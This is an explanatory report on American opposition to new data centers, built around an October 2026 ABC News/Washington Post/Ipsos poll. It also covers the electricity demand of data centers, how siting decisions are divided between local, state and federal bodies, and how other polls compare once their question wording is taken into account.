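# American opposition to new data centers: the October 2026 ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll and the local fights behind it

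## Data centers and who decides where they go

About two-thirds of Americans oppose building new data centers in the United States, according to an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll published on October 21, 2026. An even larger share oppose building them in their own communities, ABC News reported in *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

A data center is a building full of computers that store and process data, including for artificial intelligence (AI). *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026), a Congressional Research Service guide, sorts data centers by owner and purpose. A large company may run one for itself, while smaller organizations often rent space in a "colocation" center that another firm owns. A hyperscale data center is a very large one, usually for one of the biggest technology companies. The formal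 threshold is only 5,000 servers and 10,000 square feet, or about two basketball courts, but some hyperscale centers cover a million square feet or more.

### Why AI needs so many

Data centers handled email, bank records and streaming video long before the AI boom. AI companies also use them for training and inference. Training means feeding a model enormous amounts of data, which keeps many chips busy for long stretches. Inference means running the finished model each time someone sends it a request. Both rely on specialized chips called accelerators, and servers with accelerators draw far more power than ordinary ones.

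Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, a study from the federally funded Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, estimate that US data centers held 30.9 million servers in 2024, of which 4.2 million had accelerators. They expect nearly 19 million AI servers by 2030, close to 40% of the total. The equipment is also getting denser. By 2027 a single rack of AI servers, about the size of a large refrigerator, could have the peak power demand of 65 households, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. (The IEA is the International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body that tracks energy use.)

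AI-focused data centers used 50% more electricity in 2025 than the year before, against 17% for data centers as a whole, even as chips and software became more efficient. The IEA finds that the energy per AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, and that if AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 1% of what data centers consume today. But the number of users is growing, and people are using AI for tasks that need more energy. Generating video, or having an AI agent work through a long job, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

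Conventional computing still uses most data center electricity. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) projects that consumption by AI data centers will triple between 2025 and 2030, while conventional consumption will rise 40%. Combined with the agency's totals, those growth rates imply that AI used roughly a third of data center electricity in 2025 and will use a little over half by 2030.

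### What a data center needs from its surroundings

Developers usually describe a data center by its power demand, in megawatts. A 100-megawatt center can use as much power as 100,000 households, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025). Many newer AI projects are several times that size. The Chinese financial site Eastmoney (2026), in *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负*, relayed an IEA finding that fewer than 100 large AI projects would together need 50 gigawatts (50,000 megawatts), about the peak demand of the United Kingdom. That averages more than 500 megawatts per project. A large nuclear reactor produces about 1 gigawatt.

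Roughly half of a data center's electricity runs the computers, which turn it into heat. Cooling typically uses another 40%, according to Lawson and colleagues, though the share varies with the design. Many cooling systems also use water, and worries about local supply have contributed to some local bans, as Maven's Notebook's *Data Centers and Water* (2026) notes.

The amount of land data centers need varies widely. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* lists a 600-acre campus in Marana, Arizona, and 838 acres that Frederick County, Maryland, set aside for data centers near Adamstown. The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* (2026) describes a 40,000-acre project, more than twice the size of Manhattan, in Box Elder County, Utah. Most large projects are not far from a city. The IEA found that 19 of the 21 large AI data centers under construction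 in the United States are within 65 kilometers (40 miles) of a city of at least 100,000 people.

Connecting a data center that needs hundreds of megawatts to the grid often requires new high-voltage transmission lines and new or larger substations, as a column in North Dakota's Minot Daily News (2026) explained. The new lines may run near people who live miles from the data center. Power plants and transmission lines typically take several years longer to build than data centers, which causes much of the industry's frustration.

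Developers have three main ways to get power:

- They can buy it from the local utility like any other customer. Most do, and most prefer to.
- They can sign a contract with a particular power plant, which feeds the grid while the data center draws from it.
- They can build or buy a plant that supplies the data center directly, an arrangement that people in the industry call "behind the meter".

The third option gets a lot of attention because it seems to spare neighbors higher electricity bills, but it is still mostly at the planning stage. Lawson and colleagues cite an analysis by Cleanview, a firm that tracks data center projects, which found that a quarter of planned capacity would rely on such plants, but that only 2.2% of the announced behind-the-meter power was running by mid-2026. According to the IEA, a site relying on its own gas plant also has to build 30% to 70% more generating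 capacity than it needs, to ensure a steady supply. Most data centers will therefore share a grid with other customers for the foreseeable future.

### How large the boom is

In June 2026, 710 data centers were operating in the United States and another 1,062 were in planning, according to Cleanview figures that Reuters reported. Developers may delay some of the planned centers or never build them.

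Electricity use gives a better sense of scale. A one-gigawatt site running at full power all year would use a little under nine terawatt-hours. The IEA puts world consumption by data centers at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. Earlier in 2026 it projected 950 by 2030, and in November it raised that to roughly 1,000, assuming governments stick to their stated policies (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). The agency expects natural gas to supply around 60% of the electricity used by data centers in the United States by 2030 (Kitson, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, 2026).

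No one has a complete count of how much electricity American data centers use. The best-documented estimate, from Smith and colleagues, is 192 terawatt-hours for 2024, or 4.7% of all US electricity. They start from shipments of servers and chips, calculate how much electricity each device uses in a year, and add the cooling. The International Data Center Authority, a think tank, puts the US figure at 256 terawatt-hours, or 6%, as E&E News reported in *Data centers’ global power consumption jumps 17%*, and Canary Media cites nearly 313 for 2025. A year of growth explains some of the gap between the lowest and highest figures, but consumption would have had to grow more than 60% in that year to explain all of it. Differences in what each group counts probably matter too. Smith and colleagues, for instance, leave out cryptocurrency mining.

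The Berkeley researchers' central estimate for 2030 is 649 terawatt-hours, or 11.8% of US electricity, with a range from 521 to 843. The Electric Power Research Institute's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) projects a similar share, 9% to 17%. The Berkeley estimate is most sensitive to how hard the chips work. If servers doing inference are busier, and draw more power while idle, than the central case assumes, the total rises by a fifth with the same number of servers. The central estimate may be too high. Smith and colleagues lack data on where custom AI chips end up, so they assume that every one shipped worldwide goes to the United States. Lawson and colleagues also mention a study for an environmental group which concluded that current forecasts tend to overestimate how many data centers companies will build.

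Even at the low end of the Berkeley range, consumption would more than double in six years. US electricity demand rose 2% in 2025, and data centers accounted for half of the increase, according to IEA figures that Bove (2026) reported in *Half of all new electricity demand in the U.S. last year*. Smith and colleagues expect data centers to account for about a third of the growth in demand from 2024 to 2030, because they also expect strong growth from other users.

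### Who decides

The United States has no uniform federal regime for building data centers, as the legal publisher Mondaq points out, so a developer needs permission from several bodies, each of which reviews a different part of the project.

Towns and counties control how land is used. Zoning rules apply to data centers almost everywhere in the country, usually as industrial or commercial buildings, and states such as Virginia, Texas and Illinois generally leave those decisions to local governments. A developer who wants to build on farmland will often need a rezoning, in which the local government changes what may be built there. In Wilmington, Ohio, for example, a proposed $6 billion data center depended on changing four parcels from rural residential to light industrial. The decision usually falls to a council or county commission whose members are elected and live nearby. In some places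 residents can also petition to put a rezoning to a popular vote.

A local government can also impose a moratorium, a temporary halt on approving or building data centers. Officials often use the time to write rules for data centers, which their zoning code was not written to cover.

**States** hold several powers that sometimes conflict. The most technical is utility regulation. In the early 1900s, states gave electric utilities local monopolies and in return required them to serve everyone in their territory and get their rates approved. A state commission, usually called the public utility or public service commission, still enforces these terms. Where a utility also owns its power plants, the commission sets retail rates, approves major investments and reviews the utility's plans for meeting future demand. Tech Policy Press compares the commission's proceedings to a trial, with evidence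 and opposing parties.

When a utility builds a substation and a transmission line for one data center, these proceedings determine how much of the cost falls on other ratepayers, the customers who pay the utility's electricity charges. Many commissions now use a large-load tariff, a set of electricity terms for very big customers intended to make them pay the costs they cause. Columbia Law School's *Data Center Regulation* reports that such tariffs have spread widely among state regulators and advises local officials on how to take part in the hearings.

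A commission usually cannot reject a data center because the neighbors dislike it. In the Minot column, North Dakota's commission describes its authority as tied almost entirely to the utilities and power systems that serve a data center. Commissions mostly cannot act on complaints about noise or lost farmland that residents bring to rate hearings. In some states, however, an energy commission decides where large users may connect to the grid, which comes close to deciding where a data center can go.

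States also issue permits and give tax breaks, and 38 offer some kind of incentive for data centers. Towns and counties get their zoning power from the state, so a legislature can take it back. West Virginia has barred its counties and municipalities from limiting data centers "in any way". In New York, by contrast, Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a temporary statewide moratorium on new data center construction in 2026.

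**The federal government** has the least say over any particular site. Its main regulatory role is in the power system. Under the Federal Power Act, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees interstate wholesale electricity sales, interstate transmission and reliability standards, while states regulate retail sales and local distribution, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Most of Texas falls outside FERC's wholesale authority because its grid does not exchange power with neighboring states. Federal agencies also issue some of the permits that energy projects need, and the Trump administration, which treats AI as a race with China, has directed them to move faster. The federal government can also encourage building or put pressure on states that resist it, but it does not make local zoning decisions.

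This division of powers means that the people who vote on a data center and the people who live with its effects are often different groups. A county commission can approve a project for its tax revenue while the project adds to demand across a regional power market. The largest such market, run by the grid operator PJM, covers all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia, with more than 65 million people. A county can also refuse a project that would have benefited the wider state, which is the case supporters of state control tend to have in mind. But a rezoning is the only stage at which nearby residents can say no to the whole project, so they tend to raise all their objections there, including those about electricity prices, water and AI itself, even when a zoning board has little power to address them.

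### Terms for reading the polls

Ipsos conducted the October survey on its KnowledgePanel, a probability-based panel. Ipsos recruits the members of this standing group of survey takers by random selection instead of letting people volunteer. The margin of sampling error is how far a poll result may be off because of chance in who was selected. For a simple random sample of 1,000 people, it is about three percentage points in either direction. It does not cover errors caused by question wording. A topline is the document in which a pollster publishes the exact questions and overall results.

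## What the October 2026 poll asked and found

Ipsos surveyed 2,545 American adults online from October 9 to 13, 2026, finishing three weeks before the midterm elections. All the respondents were members of its KnowledgePanel. Ipsos (2026) gives the margin of sampling error for the full sample as two percentage points. That includes a small allowance for weighting, which means counting some respondents more heavily so that the sample resembles the population.

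Ipsos put some of the questions to a random half of the sample, which lets a pollster cover more subjects without making anyone's questionnaire longer. The half samples had 1,271 to 1,274 people each and a margin of 2.8 points. (Halving a sample does not double the margin, because sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of people.)

The data center results describe all adults. About a fifth of the sample were not registered to vote, so the results do not directly show how a referendum on data centers would go.

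### What people said about data centers

ABC News reports that 66% of adults oppose building new data centers in the United States and 30% support it. Opposition was 72% when the question was about a new data center in the respondent's own community. Even if only half the sample answered the national question, the margin of error would put national opposition between about 63% and 69%.

ABC News does not give the exact wording of the two questions or the answer options. In its paraphrase, neither question names a company or a site, or mentions taxes, water or electricity prices. People at a zoning hearing usually know at least some of those details, which may make them either more hostile or less hostile. The 72% is best understood as a first reaction to the idea of a data center nearby.

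The order of the questions could also have affected the answers. The same Ipsos survey asked how likely AI was to cause hacking, widespread job losses and human extinction. People who had just answered those questions might view data centers less favorably than people who had not. ABC News discusses the risks of AI first and data centers last, but the questionnaire may have used a different order.

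The biggest gap in ABC News's account is that it doesn't report how strongly people oppose new data centers. Someone who mildly dislikes the idea counts as opposed, and so does someone who would regularly go to county commission meetings to fight one. Ipsos does sometimes separate the two. For the April poll in the same series, Ipsos (2026) reported that 62% of adults disapproved of President Trump's performance and that 49% disapproved strongly. Without a similar breakdown for data centers, readers can't tell whether the poll found a broad but shallow dislike or determined opposition.

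### Party, age and place

Majorities in every party oppose a new data center in their community: 81% of Democrats, 76% of independents and 58% of Republicans. The parties are 23 points apart, but that is much less polarized than opinion of how Trump is handling AI. On that question 92% of Democrats disapprove, while 80% of MAGA Republicans approve. (MAGA Republicans identify with Trump's Make America Great Again movement, and make up about 6 in 10 Republicans.)

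Support for building new data centers nationally is highest among MAGA Republicans, at 53%, and theirs is the only group figure ABC News reports on this question. That is low for the president's strongest supporters, since Trump has promoted data centers as a way to enrich communities and beat China in AI. Many people who approve of his AI policy apparently do not want more of the data centers it depends on.

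Overall Republican support for building more data centers nationally must be between about 32% and 53%. MAGA Republicans make up 60% of Republicans, and 53% of that group supports construction, which amounts to about 32% of all Republicans. No other group's support is above 53%, so the overall figure can't be higher than that.

Opposition to a data center in one's own community is higher among people under 30 (80%) than among those 65 or older (69%). If most of the opposition came from worries about property values, one would expect older people to object more, because they are more likely to own their homes. Young adults are also more negative about AI itself, which may partly explain the difference.

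Differences by place are smaller, with opposition at 78% among rural residents, 72% in the suburbs and 69% in cities. ABC News points out that city residents are much less likely to have a data center built near them, so the question was fairly hypothetical for many of them. It may be less hypothetical for suburban residents, since developers are putting most large AI data centers fairly close to cities.

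ABC News notes that the margins of error for subgroups are larger, but does not give them. If 30% of the sample were Republicans, or about 760 people, their result would have a margin of error of nearly four points, or about five if only half of them answered the question. On those assumptions, the Republican majority against local data centers and the gap between Republicans and Democrats are both real, but the three-point difference between suburbs and cities could easily be chance.

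### Opinions of AI and opinions of data centers

Most Americans (57%) say AI is bad for society and 42% say it is good, according to ABC News. Far more call it extremely bad (17%) than extremely good (2%). Americans are more positive about AI's effect on them personally, with 50% saying it is good and 49% saying it is bad.

Groups that are more likely to think AI is bad for society are also more likely to oppose a local data center. But in each group, the share who oppose one is well above the share who think AI is bad for society, so dislike of AI does not seem to explain all of the opposition.

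| Group | Say AI is bad for society | Oppose a new data center in their community |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 57% | 72% |
| Democrats | 63% | 81% |
| Independents | 58% | 76% |
| Republicans | 47% | 58% |
| Adults under 30 | 65% | 80% |

Among all adults, 42% say AI is good for society and 72% oppose a local data center. Those shares add up to 114%, so at least 14% of adults must hold both views. The true figure is probably higher, because this minimum assumes that everyone who does not call AI good for society opposes a local data center. The same calculation for people who say AI is good for them personally gives a minimum of 22%.

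Slightly more Republicans call AI good for society (51%) than bad (47%). By the same arithmetic, at least 9% of Republicans both think AI is good for society and oppose a data center in their community, though that minimum could be off by several points because the group is smaller.

The simplest explanation is that the two questions are about different things. A person can believe that AI will make the country richer or help it compete with China, and still expect a nearby data center to bring noise and high-voltage lines. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) suggests that many Americans care most about what a data center would do to life in their community. The two opinions can also change independently. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) reports that local opposition rose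 12 points in four months while views of AI held steady.

Republican enthusiasm for AI is also limited. A lead of 51% to 47% is close to a tie, given the size of the group. More than half of Republicans (55%) see a high risk that people will lose the ability to make decisions without AI, and 54% say the federal government is doing too little to regulate it. Republicans see more benefits than Democrats do, but the difference is often one of degree. For instance, 17% of Republicans and 9% of Democrats think there is a big chance that AI will create many new jobs.

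The share of Republicans who oppose a nearby data center is 11 points higher than the share who say AI is bad for society. The gap is larger among Democrats and independents, at 18 points. An explanation of why more people oppose a nearby data center than say AI is bad for society therefore has to fit all three groups, not just Republicans.

One possible explanation is how the benefits and harms are distributed. People are less negative about AI's effect on themselves than on society: 49% say it is bad for them, and 57% say it is bad for society. Opposition to data centers, by contrast, grows when the question is about one closer to home. This makes sense if people get the same benefits from AI wherever the data centers are, since a nearby one adds construction and noise without noticeably improving the AI they use.

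Party loyalty also guides people less here than on most issues. When asked which party they trust more to handle AI, 26% of adults chose the Democrats, 19% chose the Republicans, and 49% chose neither. That was the highest share choosing neither party among the 13 issues Ipsos asked about in October, including immigration and health care. In April, the parties were almost level, with the Democrats at 19% and the Republicans at 18%.

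### How to read the gap between national and local opposition

Local opposition was six points higher than national opposition. Whether chance could explain that depends on who answered the two questions.

Suppose that half of the sample answered the national question and the other half answered the local one. Each result then has a margin of 2.8 points. The margin for the difference between them is larger than 2.8, because both results could be off. But it is smaller than 5.6, because the two errors are unrelated and will rarely both be large and push the gap the same way. The standard way to combine them is to square each margin, add the squares and take the square root:

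√(2.8² + 2.8²) = √15.68 ≈ 4.0

The gap would then be six points, give or take four, so anything from 2 to 10 points would be plausible.

Now suppose that the same people answered both questions. If the sample happened to include too many people who dislike data centers everywhere, they would push up both results equally and leave the gap alone. Only people who answered the two questions differently affect it. Say that 10% of respondents opposed only the local data center and 4% opposed only national construction. The difference is again six points, and for the full sample the margin is:

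1.96 × √((0.10 + 0.04 − 0.06²) / 2,545) ≈ 0.014

That is 1.4 points, or about 1.5 after allowing for weighting. The plausible range for the gap would narrow to about 4.5 to 7.5 points.

ABC News says several questions went to half samples, but doesn't say whether these two were among them. The gap is bigger than the margin of error either way, so local opposition is very probably higher than national opposition, though it is less clear by how much. Rounding adds a little more uncertainty, since results of 66% and 72% could come from a gap of anywhere between five and seven points.

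In the poll, 66% oppose new data centers nationally and 72% oppose one nearby. This small gap suggests that most local opponents are not NIMBYs, contrary to the usual story about local opposition. NIMBYs, from "not in my backyard", are people who want something built, but somewhere else. If everyone who opposes data centers nationally also opposes one nearby, only 6 of the 72 points of local opposition come from NIMBYs, or one local opponent in 12.

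There could be more NIMBYs than that, because some people may oppose a national building boom but welcome a data center in their own town, perhaps because the town badly needs the tax revenue. Each of them would cancel out one NIMBY in the totals. In the example above, 4% of adults hold that combination of views and 10% are NIMBYs, so NIMBYs make up about one in seven local opponents. They would be more than a small minority only if a large number of people opposed the national boom but welcomed a local data center.

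Another complication is that 4% of adults neither supported nor opposed national construction. Some of them may have no opinion about the country but have one about their own town. Part of the six points could come from them rather than from people who like data centers at a distance. The share of people who support a local data center would help settle this, but ABC News does not report it.

This is discouraging for developers. Choosing a site farther from people's homes may calm the neighbors, but it does not answer people who object to the buildout itself. However, "in the U.S." includes the respondent's own town, and some people probably pictured a data center near them when they answered the national question. If so, some of the apparent national opposition is local.

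### People without a firm view

On AI and society, 57% said bad and 42% said good. The answers about people's own lives were 50% and 49%. Both pairs add up to 99%, but probably more than 1% of Americans are undecided about AI. Ipsos probably did not offer a "not sure" option, so people who were unsure had to pick a side or leave the question blank.

The April results show how much difference offering "no opinion" makes. When Ipsos asked about the job performance of six officials and offered that option, the share of adults who chose it ranged from 17% for Vice President JD Vance to 34% for Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell. When it asked about Trump's handling of eight issues without offering the option, only 1% or 2% skipped the question. Part of the difference is because more people have made up their minds about Trump than about the Federal Reserve chair, but that is unlikely to explain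 all of it.

On national data center construction, 66% opposed, 30% supported, and 4% gave neither answer. That 4% is slightly more than on the AI questions but far less than the share who usually choose an explicit "no opinion" option, so Ipsos probably did not offer one here either. It may also have offered one and then asked undecided people which way they leaned, as it does with undecided voters in its question on House races. The totals would be much the same either way.

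*Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative*, a Pew Research Center article (Kennedy, 2026), reports that many Americans are unsure about data centers or unfamiliar with them, and CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) reports that few people claim to know a lot about them. Someone who has seen one headline about rising electricity bills and has not thought about the subject since might well choose "not sure" if a poll offers it. Without that option, the headline could be enough to tip her toward "oppose", and her answer would count as much as that of a neighbor who has read the whole permit application.

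Because the question offered no "not sure" option, the 66% result does not show that two-thirds of Americans had already decided against data centers before Ipsos contacted them. There are good reasons to leave that option out. It lets people avoid thinking about the question, and many who choose it do lean one way. Voters deciding a ballot measure on data centers can't choose "not sure" either, although they can leave it blank.

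YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026) gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. In that poll, 51% of respondents called new data centers bad for the country, 20% called them good and 29% gave neither answer. If YouGov had pressed that last group to choose, and 15 of the 29 points had gone to "bad" and 10 to "good", the result would have been 66% to 30%, with 4% not answering. Those are the same figures Ipsos found. This is only an illustration, because the two pollsters asked different questions.

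Leaving out "not sure" makes both camps look bigger than they are, but it changes the balance between them much less. Among people who gave an opinion, 72% were negative in the YouGov survey and 69% in the Ipsos one, so opponents outnumbered supporters by more than two to one in both.

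## How the result compares with other polls

Nearly every national poll in 2026 that asked about a local data center found a majority against it, usually between 57% and 75%. Opposition to data centers in the country as a whole varied more, from 34% to 66%. The October poll found 72% opposed locally, near the top of the range, and 66% opposed nationally, the highest of any poll. Its figures are probably high in large part because Ipsos gave people no easy way to say they were undecided.

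Gallup first asked about data centers in March, and its *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71% of adults opposed one in their area. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a live-interviewer telephone poll of adults later that month, found 65% opposed to an AI data center in their community. *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, also found 65% local opposition. TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026) covers a Decision Desk poll and a survey of registered voters for Heatmap Pro that found higher opposition, at 75%. The latest poll, Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*, dates from less than two weeks after the midterms.

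Fewer pollsters ask about the country as a whole. Verasight's *Most Americans use AI, but oppose building more data centers* (2026) reports 62% opposed, and Change Research (2026) found 53% of voters opposed. The June Reuters/Ipsos poll found 44% opposed (Ipsos, 2026). Global Strategy Group's *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026), a poll for the clean energy advocacy group Climate Power, reports the lowest opposition.

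| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Question | Answers | National opposition | Local opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | March 2–18 | 1,000 adults | AI data center in your area | Four, no middle | – | 71% |
| Quinnipiac University | March 19–23 | 1,397 adults | AI data center in your community | Support or oppose | – | 65% |
| Global Strategy Group | April 9–19 | 1,003 registered voters | Data centers in the US; in your community | Includes "not sure" | 34% | 44% |
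| Change Research | April | Voters | Data centers across the US | Support or oppose | 53% | – |
| Verasight | May 21–26 | 1,000 adults | Continuing to build more in the US | Four, no middle | 62% | – |
| CBS News/YouGov | June 2–4 | 2,023 adults | New data center in your area | Includes "not sure" | – | More than double the share in favor |
| Reuters/Ipsos | June 3–8 | 4,531 adults | New data centers in the US; one in your community | Five, including "neither" | 44% | 57% |
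| University of Virginia's National Security Institute | June | 3,200 adults | New AI data center in your local area | Five, including "no opinion" | – | 65% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19 | 1,320 adult citizens | New data centers in your area | Includes "neither" | – | 61% |
| Heatmap Pro, in TechRadar | Mid-August | 2,045 registered voters | Data center near your community | Scale of support | – | 75% |
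| Economist/YouGov | August 28–31 | Adults | Good or bad for the country; one in your community | Includes undecided answers | 51% ("bad") | Nearly two-thirds |
| Decision Desk/SurveyMonkey, in TechRadar | 2026 | Americans | Data center near your home | Scale of opposition | – | 69% |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | October 9–13 | 2,545 adults | New data centers in the US; one in your community | Probably no "not sure" | 66% | 72% |
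| Rasmussen Reports | November 15–17 | 1,045 likely voters | Proposal for one in your community | Scale of support | – | 57% |

### One survey, three levels of opposition

The June Reuters/Ipsos poll best shows why these numbers differ, because the same people answered several questions about data centers in the same week. Reuters based its story on the findings that 64% of adults disagreed that building data centers rapidly is mainly a good thing and that 57% would oppose one in their community. Together, these seem to show that Americans object more to data centers in general than to one nearby, the reverse of what the October poll found.

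The 64% does not measure national opposition, which Ipsos asked about separately. When asked whether they supported or opposed building new data centers in the United States, 44% of people were opposed. Reuters left the 44% out of its story, although Ipsos' *Artificial Intelligence* uses it to sum up the poll. Local opposition was 13 points higher than national opposition, and it is usually the higher of the two.

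| | New data centers in the US | One in your community | Rapid building is mainly good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable answer | 21% | 14% | 33% |
| Neither | 32% | 28% | Not offered |
| Unfavorable answer | 44% | 57% | 64% |
| Most unfavorable answer | 24% | 40% | 33% |
| Unfavorable share of those who took a side | 68% | 80% | 66% |

The question about rapid building had no middle option. Ipsos asked how well the statement described people's own views, on a scale from "extremely well" to "not at all well". Someone with no opinion could reasonably answer "not too well" because the statement isn't their view, and Ipsos would count that as disagreement. The statement is also narrower than the question about building at all, because someone who wants data centers built slowly would reject it.

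The last row of the table suggests that the missing middle option matters more than the word "rapid". Among people who took a side, 68% were against building new data centers and 66% rejected the statement about building them quickly. Those are nearly the same balance of opinion, even though the totals are 20 points apart. (Other effects could be canceling out. People tend to agree with statements that a pollster reads to them, which would offset some of the objection to speed.)

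Opposition grows, however, when the question is about the respondent's own community. Support falls from 21% to 14%, the share who are "somewhat" opposed drops from 21% to 17%, and the share who are strongly opposed rises from 24% to 40%.

In the poll, 14% of adults support having a data center near them. Reuters describes this group as people who "were okay with" one, but that description might also fit many of the 28% who neither support nor oppose it. A larger share, 38%, said that governments should not interfere with private businesses building data centers. The "pro" side in this survey therefore ranges from 14% to 38% of adults, depending on the question.

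The June poll also makes the October results easier to interpret, because Ipsos drew both samples from its KnowledgePanel. National opposition apparently jumped from 44% in June to 66% in October. But if Ipsos had not offered a "neither" option in June, and the 32% who chose it had divided in the same proportions as everyone else, about 66% would have been opposed and 31% in favor, almost exactly the October figures. If the 28% who chose "neither" on the local question had split evenly, opposition would have been 71%, against 72% in October. Opinion may well have hardened over those four months, but comparing these two polls cannot show whether it did.

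### How much the answer options matter

Leaving out a "not sure" option affects web surveys more than telephone surveys, because telephone respondents can still tell the interviewer that they don't know. In Pew Research Center's data center survey (2026), the "no answer" category includes telephone respondents who say they don't know, unless "not sure" was one of the choices. In that case, it covers only refusals and skipped questions.

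Offering a middle option has a fairly clear effect on the local results. Gallup, which didn't offer one, found 71% opposed and 27% in favor. The three June and July surveys that did offer one found 57%, 61% and 65% opposed. In the Annenberg survey, 14% were in favor and 25% took neither side.

Gallup found 10 points more opposition than Annenberg and 13 points more support, so its opposition figure was about a sixth higher and its support figure was nearly double. The surveys took place months apart, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that undecided people split more evenly than everyone else when they have to choose. If so, a poll without a middle option overstates support by a larger proportion than it overstates opposition.

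Answer options can also distort the gap between national and local opposition. RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* cites an earlier Economist/YouGov poll in which 60% opposed a data center in their community and 48% said new ones were bad for the country. On the national question, people could answer "neither good nor bad" or "don't know", according to The Common Sense's *Americans Divided On New Data Centers* (2026). About 30% took neither side on that question, compared with 16% on the local one, which may account for some of the 12-point gap.

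Still, local opposition was higher in every poll in the table that gives both figures. Blue Rose Research and Climate Power's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) comes closer to measuring NIMBYs directly. In that survey, 52% would not support data centers near areas where people live, and another 8% did not oppose them in general but would not support one in their own community. By that measure, NIMBYs make up roughly an eighth of the people unwilling to have a data center nearby, in line with the low estimates from the October poll. Gallup attributes its result to a "not in my backyard" attitude, but its report gives no national figure to support this.

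### Adults, voters and wording

Polling only registered voters leaves out about a quarter of adults but probably changes the results very little. In the June Reuters/Ipsos sample, 87% of Republicans and 83% of Democrats were registered, compared with 61% of everyone else. Limiting the sample to registered voters therefore gives more weight to both Democrats, who are the most opposed to a local data center (66%), and Republicans, who are the least opposed (51%). If registered people hold the same views as others in their party, these shifts cancel out and local opposition stays at 57%.

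The polls of voters also disagree with one another, with local opposition of 44%, 57% and 75%. Differences that large must come mostly from something else. Rasmussen's wording may explain some of its lower figure. Rasmussen Reports' *Questions* (2026) shows that its June question began by telling people that the industry is building massive data centers "needed to meet the demand" from AI. If the November question began the same way, respondents heard an argument for building before they gave an opinion. (The word "massive" may have pushed some of them in the other direction.)

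The Global Strategy Group result is harder to explain. It found 43% of voters in favor of national construction and 34% opposed, in the same month that Change Research found 36% in favor and 53% opposed. Offering "not sure" should shrink both groups, not change which is larger. The poll used an online panel, and its sponsor wanted to know how wind and solar power could win voters over, but neither fact accounts for the gap. Its overall level of opposition is best treated as an outlier, though its comparisons among its own respondents are more useful.

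The polls also differ on which groups object most. In the October poll, people under 30 were 11 points more opposed to a local data center than people over 65. Gallup found no meaningful differences by age, or between cities and the countryside. Sample size alone may explain the different age results. The Washington Times (2026) gives Gallup's margin of error as four points for all 1,000 respondents. For an age group of 200 people, it would be about nine points, and for the difference between two such groups, nearly 13, so Gallup could easily have missed an 11-point gap. Gallup did find differences by region, with opposition at 76% in the Midwest and 75% in the South, compared with 63% in the West.

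### How much people know

Most Americans have heard about the debates over building data centers, but fewer than a third have heard a lot. In the June Reuters/Ipsos poll, 31% had heard a lot, 46% a little and 23% nothing. In that month's CBS poll, most people felt they did not know a lot about data centers. Six months earlier, *Most Americans know little about data centers, poll finds* (Aton, 2025) described ordinary people as barely paying attention.

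About 60% of voters in the Global Strategy Group poll were hearing a lot or some about data centers in the country, but only 35% were hearing that much about data centers in their own community. One in five had heard nothing about data centers and did not know where the nearest one was.

These are people's ratings of their own knowledge, and people who have heard a lot about data centers may not understand them well. A person could follow every story about a local project and still be badly wrong about how much water it would use.

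CBS found that people tend not to favor a data center nearby, no matter how much they feel they know about data centers. It also found that the less they feel they know, the less likely they are to favor one (Miller, 2026, *CBS poll*), which offers some support for the idea that people would object less if they knew more.

Global Strategy Group found nearly the opposite among rural voters in counties with disputed projects. They were hearing the most about local data centers and were among the most hostile, with 46% unfavorable and 34% favorable, compared with 35% unfavorable and 39% favorable among voters overall. This result is partly circular, because the pollster counted a county as disputed partly on the basis of opposition that had already appeared there. Voters in counties with existing data centers had views much like everyone else's, so living in the same county as one does not seem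 to change many minds.

### Is the opposition soft?

Much of the opposition to data centers is arguably soft, meaning that new information or a better offer would easily change it. In the June Reuters/Ipsos poll, 40% of adults were strongly opposed to a local data center, but only 31% had heard a lot about the debate, so at least 9% were strongly opposed without having heard a lot about it.

Fortune's *Data center opposition goes national despite only 8 percent living near one* (2026) reports that only 8% of opponents say they live near a data center, so most are reacting to what they have heard or expect. The figure is weak evidence that opponents differ from other Americans, most of whom don't live near one either.

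Support also depends on the conditions attached to a data center. Voters in the Global Strategy Group poll opposed a local data center by nine points, but supported one by 31 points if it was powered by clean energy instead of fossil fuels. The University of Virginia researchers asked people who did not support a local data center what one-time tax rebate would change their minds, and the median answer was $10,000.

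Both results have caveats. Voters opposed a data center by 18 points when it came with new gas or diesel generators next to the site, and the IEA expects natural gas to supply most of the electricity for American data centers in 2030, so many communities will not get the offer that voters liked. Among non-supporters, 22% would accept only a rebate of more than $1 million. And a person who would accept $10,000 to live near a data center may still firmly believe that it would make her life worse.

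The best evidence that the opposition is firm is that most opponents choose the strongest available answer. The share of adults strongly opposed to a local data center was 48% in the Gallup poll, 45% in both the Decision Desk and University of Virginia polls, 44% in Annenberg's, 40% in Reuters/Ipsos and 38% in Rasmussen's. In each poll, between 65% and 72% of opponents were strongly opposed. This proportion hardly changes with the answer options, so most of the opposition is not coming from undecided people who were forced to choose.

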